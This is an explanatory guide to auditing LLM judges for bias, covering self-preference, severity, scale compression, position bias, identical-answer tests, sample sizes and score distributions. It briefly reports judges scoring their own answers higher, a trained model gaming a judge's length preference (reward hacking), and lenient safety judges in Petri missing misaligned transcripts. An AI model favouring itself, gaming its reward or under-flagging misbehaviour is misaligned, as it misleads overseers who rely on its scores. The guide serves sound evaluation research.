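# Testing LLM judges for bias: self-preference, unequal scoring and uneven score distributions

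## What an LLM judge does and how its scores can be biased

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text that another language model wrote. It receives a prompt with a question, an answer and the criteria for a good answer, and returns a grade. Developers adopted LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count the words an answer shares with a reference text. The same model can grade differently if the prompt, scale or settings change, so "judge" here means the model together with all three. The author of an answer is the model or person that wrote it. The human reference is a set of ratings that people gave to the answers the judge grades.

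Like a teacher marking work, an LLM judge may score every answer too low or give nearly every answer a score near the middle of the scale. It may also score its own answers higher than they deserve.

### Scoring one answer and choosing between two

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the two common forms of judging as functions in *Justice or Prejudice?*. In scoring, the judge receives an instruction I, a question Q and one response R, and returns a number, y = LLM(I, Q, R). In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses instead of one and returns a preference, y = LLM(I, Q, R1, R2).

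Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a model answers that air scatters blue light more than red. A judge told to score the answer from 1 to 5 for correctness and completeness might return a 4. If the judge were also given a second answer, such as that the sky reflects the sea, and told to pick the better one, it would return "first".

Ye and colleagues warn that when a judge scores a single answer without a reference answer, the context can easily sway the score. Comparing two answers avoids this problem, but their order can then affect the result, sometimes a great deal. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open-weight models compare the same pairs of answers in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

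### Where the scores go

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of LLM judges. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of 1.09 percentage points between neighbouring models in the top ten they examined. In their own panel, answers got 6.7 points more support on average when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote them. They compare only the sizes of these figures, since they did not rerank AlpacaEval, but a bias that large could reorder such a leaderboard.

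Developers also train models on judges' scores. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model five times with the same scoring rubric, changing only the judge. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339, against 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was therefore about half the largest gain from training. Scores also varied with the judge on GPQA Diamond, a science test with fixed correct answers, from 0.345 to 0.406. This second result matters because HealthBench itself relies on a judge, and Liu and colleagues used one of their five training judges, which might make the HealthBench comparison suspect.

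Safety evaluations are a third use of LLM judges. In Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and a judge then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. According to Anthropic, the judges also pick out the most worrying transcripts for people to read. A lenient judge could therefore make the average score look too good and also fail to flag transcripts that people should read.

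### A model of a score

It helps to split a score into parts, because different biases call for different tests and different repairs. For judge i and an answer by author j:

score = a_i + c_i × quality + b_ij + noise

Quality is the score the answer deserves on the scale of the human reference. In practice, the average human rating stands in for it. The offset a_i moves all of the judge's scores up or down by the same amount. The slope c_i is the number of points the judge adds when quality rises by one point. The term b_ij is the judge's favour towards author j, in points, and the noise is whatever remains. A perfect judge has an offset of 0, a slope of 1 and no favour towards any author.

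Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit almost the same equation to the scores of nine judges, with separate terms for a judge's own answers and for those of other models from the same developer. In their example, a judge has a slope of 0.8, an offset of zero and a bonus of 0.25 for its own answers. If its own answer and another model's both have quality 0.5, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

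If the same judge's own answer is worth 0.3 and the rival's is worth 0.6, the judge scores them 0.49 and 0.48. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that the judge was impartial. If its own answer is worth 0.8 and the rival's is worth 0.5, the scores are 0.89 and 0.40, and about half of that gap reflects the real difference in quality. This is why Spiliopoulou and colleagues insist on reference scores from someone other than the judge.

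The biases that an audit looks for can now be stated exactly.

A judge shows self-preference when b_ii, its favour towards itself, is higher than its favour towards others. It shows family preference when b_ij is raised for authors from its own developer or model line. Inequitable scoring is the general case and covers any difference among the b_ij, whichever author benefits. Only the differences matter, because adding half a point to every b_ij and subtracting half a point from a_i would leave every score unchanged. The usual convention therefore makes each judge's favours average zero across authors.

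Severity is the average amount by which a judge scores below the human reference. It is close to the offset with its sign reversed, but it also depends on the slope. When the favours cancel out, severity equals (1 − c_i) × average quality − a_i. Consider a judge on a scale of 1 to 5 with an offset of 1.5 and a slope of 0.5. An answer worth 1 gets a 2, one worth 3 gets a 3, and one worth 5 gets a 4. This pattern, in which weak answers score too high and strong ones too low, is called scale compression. The same judge has a severity of zero on a set of answers that averages 3 and 0.75 on a set that averages 4.5, so severity depends on the answers as well as the judge.

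Compression can also look like unfairness. The same judge gives an average of 2.5 to an author whose answers merit a 2, and an average of 3.5 to an author whose answers merit a 4. The first author's scores are half a point too high and the second's are half a point too low, but the judge favours neither, since any author with answers of the same quality would get the same scores. Inequitable scoring therefore has to mean a gap from the human reference that still depends on the author after accounting for the slope.

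In a pairwise comparison, the judge picks author j over author k when c_i × (quality_j − quality_k) + (b_ij − b_ik) + noise is above zero. The offset cancels, so we cannot use comparisons to tell whether a judge is harsh. A low slope makes favouritism worse, because the same bonus can then overturn a larger quality gap. For example, a bonus of 0.25 can overturn a gap of up to about 0.31 when the slope is 0.8, and up to 1.25 when the slope is 0.2.

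The equation has limits. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it ignores the ends of the scale, where a judge that already gives its own answers a 5 has no room to show further favour. Educational testing has a tool for the first problem, the many-facet Rasch model, which works with the odds of one score against the next. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to 17 judges rating news summaries from 1 to 5:

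log [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = quality − judge severity − criterion severity − threshold k

Each step up the scale has its own threshold, so a 5 can be much harder to earn than a 4. This form of the model, however, has no separate slope for each judge and no term for favour, so the effects of both end up in the residuals.

The noise is also not always random, and averaging over more summaries will not remove errors concentrated on one criterion. Cong and colleagues measured how far each rating strayed from the fitted model, and called a rating hard if it strayed more than the median for its group of raters. For the LLM judges, 74.7% of ratings of factual consistency with the source article were hard, compared with 34.8% of ratings of coherence. For people, the figures were 50.8% and 57.3%.

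The favour term shows which author gains but not why. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a judge's score is true reward plus bias plus noise, and the bias depends on features of the text, such as its length. If a judge favours long answers and one author writes long ones, that author's b_ij will be high even though the judge cannot identify who wrote them. In training, one model writes all the answers, so any favour towards that author itself is the same for every answer, and the harm comes from bias towards features of the text. Liu and colleagues found that, with one of their five judges, the share of answers reaching a 4,000-character cap rose from about 4% before training to 97% after.

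### Three kinds of uniformity

People who want a fair judge often look for some kind of evenness. They could mean at least three things by that, and a judge can be even in any of these senses without being fair.

Uniformity across scores means that the judge uses every point on the scale about equally often. A judge that picked scores at random would do this, but an accurate judge would not if most of the answers were good, because most of its scores should then be high. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, the average scores that judges gave to models mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1. They attribute this to good answers, which is plausible, but lenience or a ceiling effect (bunching at the top score) would look the same from the scores alone. Tests of the score distribution therefore need outside evidence about the quality of the answers.

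Uniformity across authors means that every author gets the same average mark, and it sounds the fairest. The table below shows how four invented judges score answers on a scale of 1 to 5. People rate author P's answers 2 on average and author Q's answers 4.

| Judge | Offset | Slope | Favour to P | Favour to Q | Average for P | Average for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
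| Compressed | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Constant | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Partial | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |

The constant judge gives every answer a 3, so it treats both authors equally but its scores are useless. The partial judge produces the same two averages through favouritism, by adding a point for the weak author and taking one from the strong author. Comparing averages therefore can't distinguish these two judges. The only judge in the table that scores both authors correctly also has the largest gap between their averages.

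Some real judges come close to giving everything the same score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story ingredients from a fixed list, and had all ten score every set from 1 to 7 without knowing which model chose it. On every criterion, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores, and Chae and colleagues judged that both lacked the basic ability to tell the sets apart. Llama's average scores still looked impartial, at 5.51 for its own sets and 5.47 for the others. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, gave its own sets 1.09 points more than the others, and nearly every other judge also ranked those sets among the best.

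The two flat judges also distorted the results for the whole group. Judges seemed to favour their own sets by 0.18 points when all ten were included, but by only 0.003 without those two. One likely reason is that the analysis used the same slope for all judges. A judge that gives everything about 5.5 will then seem generous to below-average sets, and if some of those are its own, the generosity counts as self-preference.

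Uniformity across judges, meaning that several judges agree, is reassuring only if their errors are independent, and judges trained on similar text may well share a bias. If every judge in a panel scores author Q half a point too high, they will agree perfectly, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error. The same happens with people. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* cites a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed well while their ratings bunched at the lenient end.

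Agreement also depends on how it is measured. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score student essays in two languages. On the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1,000, all 12 judges correlated similarly with human scores (.47 to .56), but the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average. Correlation doesn't reflect this offset, which hardly matters when a single judge ranks the essays but can determine who fails when there is a pass mark.

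### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these problems had names well before language models existed, because schools and employers have long relied on people to mark other people's work. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, drew on about 75 years of research on human raters and explained how to study five effects: severity or leniency, central tendency, randomness, halo, and differential severity.

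The definitions in Eckes (2017), *Rater effects*, fit the score model well. A severe rater gives scores that are consistently too low compared with other raters or a benchmark, which mainly reflects the offset. Central tendency means keeping to the middle of the scale, as a judge does when its slope is low and its offset puts its scores there. If the scores bunch elsewhere, the general term is restriction of range. Differential severity, which Eckes calls rater bias, means being harsher on some groups, criteria or tasks than on others. When the groups are authors, it corresponds to differences among the b_ij. Randomness corresponds to the model's noise term.

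Halo has no symbol in the equation because it only arises when a judge scores several qualities of the same answer. The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined the term for ratings in which a general impression of a person influences the rating of each quality. A judge with a strong halo might give an answer a high accuracy score because it is well written. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people, and found that scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect.

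Eckes also warns that raters can agree closely with each other and still be inaccurate, and studies of LLM judges have since found the same.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) borrows the term "egocentric bias" from psychology to describe a model that ranks its own outputs highly whatever their quality. Its benchmark, CoBBLEr, tests for six biases. Sixteen models answered 50 questions, and each model then compared pairs of answers, which were labelled with neutral names such as "System Star" and shown in both orders. Picking at random would have given an egocentric score of 0.24. GPT-4 scored 0.78, ChatGPT 0.58 and Llama 2 0.06.

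In the terms of the score model, these figures add a judge's favour towards itself to its real lead in quality. Koo and colleagues expected an unbiased judge to choose itself and others equally often, but they also pointed out that GPT-4 may write better answers than a small model like Koala. They tried to rule quality out with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, on which all the models scored between about 0.81 and 0.86. That is weak evidence, since a measure that scores GPT-4 so close to models a fraction of its size probably misses most of what makes an answer good. Later measures of self-preference are designed to remove the effect of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for instance, compares the rank that a model's own judge gives an answer with the ranks that outside judges give the same answer.

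## Designing the audit: answers, authors, human raters and repeats

An audit has to estimate a judge's offset, its slope and its favour towards each author. Some sets of scores, however large, can't separate the three, so the auditor has to make the choices below before the judge scores anything.

### Answers, authors and judges

The answers should range from bad to excellent. If they all deserve about a 4, an accurate judge and a judge that gives everything a 4 will produce the same scores. Recent models write mostly good answers to ordinary questions, so an auditor may need to add weaker ones from small or old models. Pairwise comparisons also need a range, from closely matched pairs to distant ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) used texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and found that presentation order mostly affected judgments of pairs that were close on the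 teachers' scale. An audit with only distant pairs would largely miss this effect.

The audit should collect answers to the same questions from the judge itself, another model from the same developer and several models from other developers. An audit with only one rival model can show that the judge overrates itself relative to that rival, but not whether it is favouring itself or marking the rival down.

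In a crossed design, every judge scores every answer. If judge 1 scored only author P and judge 2 only author Q, a higher average for P could mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Suppose instead that both judges score both authors, and that judge 1 is also author P. Judge 1 gives P an average of 4.2 and Q an average of 3.6, while judge 2 gives them 3.9 and 3.8. P therefore leads by 0.6 points with judge 1 and 0.1 with judge 2. Subtracting the second lead from the first removes both judges' offsets and, if their slopes are equal, the real difference in quality. The remaining 0.5 points are favour, but they could come from judge 1 favouring P or judge 2 favouring Q. Human ratings of the same answers are needed to tell which.

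An auditor can cross prompts in the same way. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a design in which every model rates every response under every prompt several times. The auditor can then distinguish prompts that shift all scores up or down, which matters if there is a pass mark, from prompts that change which responses rank higher.

### Keeping the judge fixed

Neither the judge nor the human raters should know who wrote an answer. The auditor removes model names and phrases such as "as an AI developed by", uses neutral labels and shuffles the answers. A judge may still recognise its own style, so these steps remove only the effect of naming the author.

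The judge also has to stay the same throughout the audit. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) treat the judge as including the model version, the prompt, the settings, the template that formats the conversation, the program that reads the verdict and the software that runs the model. In their study, the program that reads the verdict rejected 211 of the 612 verdicts from one judge, Devstral Small 2, because the judge had wrapped them in code formatting. That exceeded their 1% limit for unreadable verdicts, so they reported no bias results for that judge.

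Models that run on a provider's servers are harder to keep the same throughout an audit. Sunkavalli found that providers changed essay judges without notice, and that a judge could disappear mid-study. It helps to collect all the scores within a short period, save the raw replies, and use a model with downloadable weights if someone will need to repeat the audit.

Repeated calls on the same answer measure the judge's noise. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three calls per answer, with the randomness setting at zero and stored replies switched off. Repeating calls is a poor substitute for testing more answers because a judge tends to make the same mistake each time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives the effective number of independent judgments as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is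 the number of calls and ρ is the correlation between them. Five calls with a correlation of 0.9 provide about 1.1 independent judgments.

Finally, the auditor should write down the tests and thresholds before seeing any scores. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a judge with no bias has a 64% chance of finding at least one "bias". Recording predictions in advance also makes it clear when they fail. Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would all show little position bias, but only one did. The auditor should also do any tuning of the judge's prompt at this stage, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises using answers that the human raters will not score.

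### Why one human rater is not enough

If the judge gives an answer a 4 and the only human rater gives it a 2, either could be wrong. Adding a second human rater who sees neither score lets auditors estimate how much human ratings vary by chance. That variation limits how well any judge can agree with people.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives the limit. Treat each human average as the deserved score plus random error. Its reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between answers:

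reliability = variance of deserved scores / variance of human averages

If a judge gave every answer exactly the score it deserved, its correlation with the human averages would still be only the square root of those averages' reliability.

Ratings of spoken English show how low the limit can be. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed 140 speeches that about 80 trained raters had each scored for fluency. The reliability of a single rater was 0.371. If errors are independent, averaging k raters with single-rater reliability r gives a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which leads to these limits:

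| Raters per speech | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation for a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

So two raters are enough to estimate the limit, but with only two it may be low. For subjective ratings, *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) suggests starting with 12 raters and checking the reliability before deciding whether to recruit more.

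A judge can agree with the average of two raters better than the raters agree with each other, because averaging removes some of their error. The agreement between two raters is therefore not the upper limit for a judge, although researchers often use it as one. On one set of school essays, the two raters' agreement with each other was 0.72, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Uto's scoring model reached 0.80 with the human average, and the estimated limit was 0.92.

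Random error in the human ratings averages out of the offset, but it makes the slope look too low when the auditor fits the judge's scores to those ratings. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.54, a perfectly accurate judge would appear to have a slope of 0.54, which an auditor could mistake for scale compression.

Errors that the raters share are worse, because averaging does not remove them. Uto warns that they can make the true limit lower than the estimate. If both raters favor long answers, a judge whose scores don't depend on length will look biased against them.

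### How many answers

Suppose the auditor wants to detect an average gap of 0.3 points between the judge and the human reference. For each answer, subtract the human average from the judge's score, and suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 1. The number of answers needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.3² ≈ 87

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. Halving the gap to 0.15 quadruples the number needed to about 348. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human-rated answers per condition, but an audit with 30 would reliably detect only gaps of about half a point or more.

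Comparing the judge's average gap for two authors takes more answers than measuring one gap, because both averages contain error. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 174 answers from each author if the gaps again had a standard deviation of 1. Many published checks are much smaller. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated 54 submissions per task to validate a judge. The judge scored submissions made with GPT models 0.33 points above the human average and those made with Claude models 0.16 above it. These figures are weak evidence of unequal treatment, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.17 would take about 540 submissions per family under the same assumptions.

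People are the expensive part of an audit. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many ratings they must supply when the judge scores N answers and people rate a random subset of n. Rearranging Kim's formula gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

Here n* is the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. If n* is 200, R² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 answers, people need to rate only 65 answers. Adding more judge scores cannot reduce that number below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

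The saving applies to estimating how good the answers are. Estimating the judge's own gap uses only answers that both the judge and people have scored, so all 87 answers need human ratings.

### When several answers share a question

The calculation treats the 87 differences as independent, but a judge that misinterprets a question may misjudge every answer to it. The usual correction multiplies the required number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between differences for the same question. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, which makes the factor 1.9. Applied here, that factor raises the requirement from 87 answers to about 165, spread over 17 questions.

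Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared neighbouring models on a test with about 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was 0.001, but for one pair of models the required sample rose from 432 questions to 13,621 because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the margin of error when answers to the same question are correlated. These standard errors are too small when there are few questions, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out, and 17 questions is few enough for this to be a problem. Adding questions is usually better than adding answers to the same ones.

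Comparing authors is easier when they all answer the same questions. Within each question, the auditor can subtract the judge's gap for one author from its gap for another, which cancels any error that affects both answers equally. The sample size is then the number of questions, and 87 are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 if these within-question differences have a standard deviation of 1.

### Swapping the order

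Before a pairwise audit, the judge should see each pair in both orders. The score model can include position bias as a bonus for whichever answer comes first. Swapping the order then changes the verdict whenever this bonus is larger than the better answer's lead, which explains why close pairs are affected most. If the judge's own answers always came first, the bonus would look like self-preference.

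In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs. If the judge can declare a tie, the auditor should count pairs with a tie in one order and a win in the other separately from full reversals.

These rates do not show whether the judge favours one position or is just inconsistent on close pairs. Norman and colleagues therefore also measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Across 21 judges, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency across repeated calls. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent, so repeated calls cannot replace swapping the order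 of the answers.

### Two identical answers

Another check is to submit the same answer twice and see whether the judge prefers one copy. In a June 2026 study, which they later expanded, Usami and colleagues call such a preference "dark current", after the current a light sensor produces in darkness.

In an early experiment, three small models compared 40 pairs of identical text, 40 pairs of empty answers and 40 pairs containing only spaces. All three models declared a tie on every pair with text, but Llama 3.1 8B picked a winner in all 80 blank pairs. Usami and colleagues first reported this as a 67% rate of invented preferences across all 120 pairs. They now count blank answers separately because the pooled figure wrongly suggested that the model had a problem with ordinary text.

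The main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels answers as better or worse. Each judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer, and also with a worse answer of similar length. The second comparison was necessary because a judge that always declared a tie would pass the first. The study tested two judges, each with a neutral prompt and a strict one that allowed a win only for a material advantage. A judge passed if, with 95% confidence, it preferred one of two identical answers less than 5% of the time and chose the better answer over the worse one at least 75% of the time.

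Neither judge reported a false preference in 102 pairs under either prompt. With no failures in n pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.9% here. Getting that bound below 5% requires at least 59 pairs. Both judges also passed the second test with the neutral prompt, choosing the better answer 82% and 87% of the time. Both failed it with the strict prompt, at 59% and 79%. The 79% result had a lower bound of 74.5%, just below the threshold, which someone could easily have lowered after seeing the result.

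Two other judges were then given the same test. With the neutral prompt, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, invented a preference in 2 of 102 pairs (2%). It did not pass because the upper bound on that rate was 6%. In a larger test with 485 new questions, another judge invented no preferences and passed both tests overall. With the strict prompt, however, it chose the better answer in only 38% of comparisons on questions that tested precise instruction-following.

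A judge can also pass the identical-answer test because exact copies are easy to spot. Llama 3.1 8B tied on all 40 copies, but when Usami and colleagues gave it 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, it never declared a tie. In 58 of the pairs, it chose the answer in the same position in both orders. The identical-answer test also can't detect favouritism, because both answers have the same author.

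### When a panel can do without human ratings

Human ratings are expensive, so many developers rank models using LLM judges alone. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that whether this can recover the correct ranking depends on the number of possible scores on the scale.

With two scores, such as pass and fail, a single imperfect judge can put authors in the right order if it does better than chance and makes errors at the same rates for every author. For example, if it passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an author who is right 60% of the time gets a pass rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and one who is right 40% of the time gets 50%. The order is correct, though the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20.

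If a judge treats its own answers differently but everyone else's alike, Vossler and colleagues prove that two judges and four authors are enough on a two-score scale. Suppose both judges are also authors. Each judge's scores for its own answers are unusable, but both judges score the other two authors. If those two authors differ in quality, their scores can be used to convert one judge's pass rates into the other's, which puts all four authors on one scale.

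When the scale has three or more scores, the authors' true ranking can be impossible to recover, even with unlimited answers and judges that treat every author alike. Suppose a judge gives author P a 2 on every answer, and gives author Q a 1 on 30% of answers, a 2 on 30% and a 3 on 40%. If the judge is perfect, Q is better, with an average of 2.1 against P's 2.0. But if the judge gives a 2 to half the answers that deserve a 1, and is otherwise correct, then 60% of Q's answers deserve a 1 and 40% deserve a 3. Q's true average is then 1.8, so P is better. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, so choosing between them requires outside evidence about the judge's errors.

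The proofs also assume that a judge makes the same errors for every author, or at least for every author except itself. A fairness audit has to test that assumption. Vossler and colleagues checked how much the estimated rankings changed on five benchmarks as they relaxed it. On three, the correlation between the new and original rankings stayed above 0.95. It fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a mathematics test with three possible scores, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong. They recommend running this check on any ranking that relies on judges alone, and collecting trusted scores if the order changes.

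## Reading the score distribution

Once the judge has scored the answers, the auditor can count how often it gave each score. The counts need no human ratings, and they quickly expose a judge that gives almost everything a 4. They are also easy to misread. Suppose that people and two judges, P and F, score the same 100 answers from 1 to 5, with these results:

| Score | People | Judge P | Judge F |
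|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

A histogram is a bar chart of counts like these. It is the best place to start because every other measure reduces the counts to one number and so loses information.

| Measure | People | Judge P | Judge F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.00 | 3.65 | 3.00 |
| Share of top scores | 10% | 5% | 20% |
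| Share of tied pairs | 25% | 45% | 19% |
| Entropy, in bits | 2.12 | 1.40 | 2.32 |
| Excess kurtosis | −0.50 | 0.28 | −1.30 |
| Chi-square against an even spread | 30 | 127.5 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance from people | 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

### Top scores and ties

The share of top scores is the percentage of answers that get the highest possible score. A high share can mean a ceiling effect or a set of very good answers. A low share doesn't rule out bunching at another score. Judge P gives a 5 to only 5% of answers but a 4 to 60%. The share of the most common score is therefore worth reporting too.

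When a judge gives n answers the same score, they form n(n − 1)/2 tied pairs. Judge P gave 60 answers a 4, which makes 1,770 tied pairs. Across all scores, 2,225 of the 4,950 possible pairs tie, so P's scores can't be used to pick the better answer in 45% of pairs.

Ties can harm a judge's ranking less than the histogram suggests. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, to each of 70 research-level mathematics problems. People had checked every solution. Four open-weight models then each scored every solution 64 times on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant completely correct and rigorous.

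The two GPT-OSS judges, from OpenAI, used most of the scale. The scores from the two Qwen3 judges, from Alibaba, clustered near 10, especially those from the larger one. More than half of the model-written solutions were wrong, so good answers can't explain this ceiling effect.

| Judge | Scores | Correct solution outscores a wrong one | Correct solution ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Piled up near 10 | 69.5% | 62.6% |
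| Qwen3 30B | Near 10 | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Spread out | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Spread out | 69.0% | 72.1% |

The judge with the worst ceiling effect did slightly better than the smaller GPT-OSS judge in the middle column, which counts a tie as half a win. Averaging over 64 calls probably helped, since averages of 9.8 and 9.6 can separate two solutions that would both get a 10 from a single call. The Qwen3 judges did worse at putting a correct solution first, which is where a ceiling effect should hurt most. But there are only two models from each developer, so some other difference between the two developers' models could be responsible.

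Bunched scores also inflate agreement between judges. If two judges independently score answers at random, each giving a 5 to 90% of them and a 4 to the rest, their scores will match 82% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a comparison of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, reports that some of its high agreement figures coincided with scores near the ceiling and did not indicate better discrimination between good and bad answers.

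### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a judge spreads its scores. If p_k is the share of answers that get score k, then

entropy = −Σ p_k × log₂(p_k)

A score that the judge never uses adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 bits for a judge that always gives the same score, and log₂(5) = 2.32 bits for one that uses five scores equally often. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used scores that would produce the same entropy, which is more intuitive. That number is 4.4 for the people in the example, 2.6 for judge P and 5 for judge F.

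*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the instructions. The researchers needed this measure because a judge that gave every answer the same score would look perfectly stable. They withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, from April 2026, after review, and the rebuilt version covers 25 judges. The judges rated 250 summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, and the entropy of each judge's scores ranged from 1.03 to 2.08 bits, with a median of 1.75. This is equivalent to using between 2.0 and 4.2 scores equally often, with a median of 3.4. Thirteen judges used all five scores and the other twelve used four.

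Bellibatlu and colleagues correctly conclude that no judge had collapsed onto a single score. Whether any judge used too few scores depends on the entropy of the human ratings, which they do not report. However, the most common human score, a 4, made up 34.8% of the ratings, so the entropy must be at least 1.58 bits, its value if two scores had 34.8% each and a third had the rest. The judge with 1.03 bits therefore spread its scores less than people did, but the median judge may have spread them more or less than people did.

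Using the whole scale did not make the judges accurate. The best of the 25 judges matched the human score on 45.2% of the summaries, about ten percentage points better than a judge that always answered 4.

Entropy also doesn't depend on where the scores fall on the scale. It is 1 bit whether a judge gives half the answers a 1 and half a 5, or half a 3 and half a 4.

### Kurtosis

Excess kurtosis is high when most scores lie very close to the average and a few lie far from it:

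excess kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / variance² − 3

Subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal bell curve.

In *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026) used kurtosis to study judges that overuse particular numbers. They suspected that the cause was alignment, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and write answers people like. To test this, they compared four small models from 2023 and 2024 before and after alignment. The models scored 1,000 translations for each of seven language pairs on a scale from 0 to 9, and also scored corrections of grammatical errors. Each final score was the average of ten attempts.

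After alignment, the translation scores often piled up around 8. The effect was strongest for translations from English to German, where the human scores had an excess kurtosis of 1.48:

| Judge | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation with people before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
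| Qwen2 7B | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(One table in the paper gives 21.05 for the aligned Qwen2, but two others give 4.21, so the higher figure is probably a copy of Llama's.)

If a judge gave 99.25% of translations one score and all the others a second score, its scores would have a kurtosis of about 128.

Sato and colleagues conclude that alignment causes the bunching. Their grammar correction results are consistent with this, as kurtosis rose in all 12 comparisons. On translation it rose in only 15 of 28, and 12 of those 15 involved Gemma or Mistral. Alignment improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation comparisons, so the judges usually became more useful, even when their scores bunched more.

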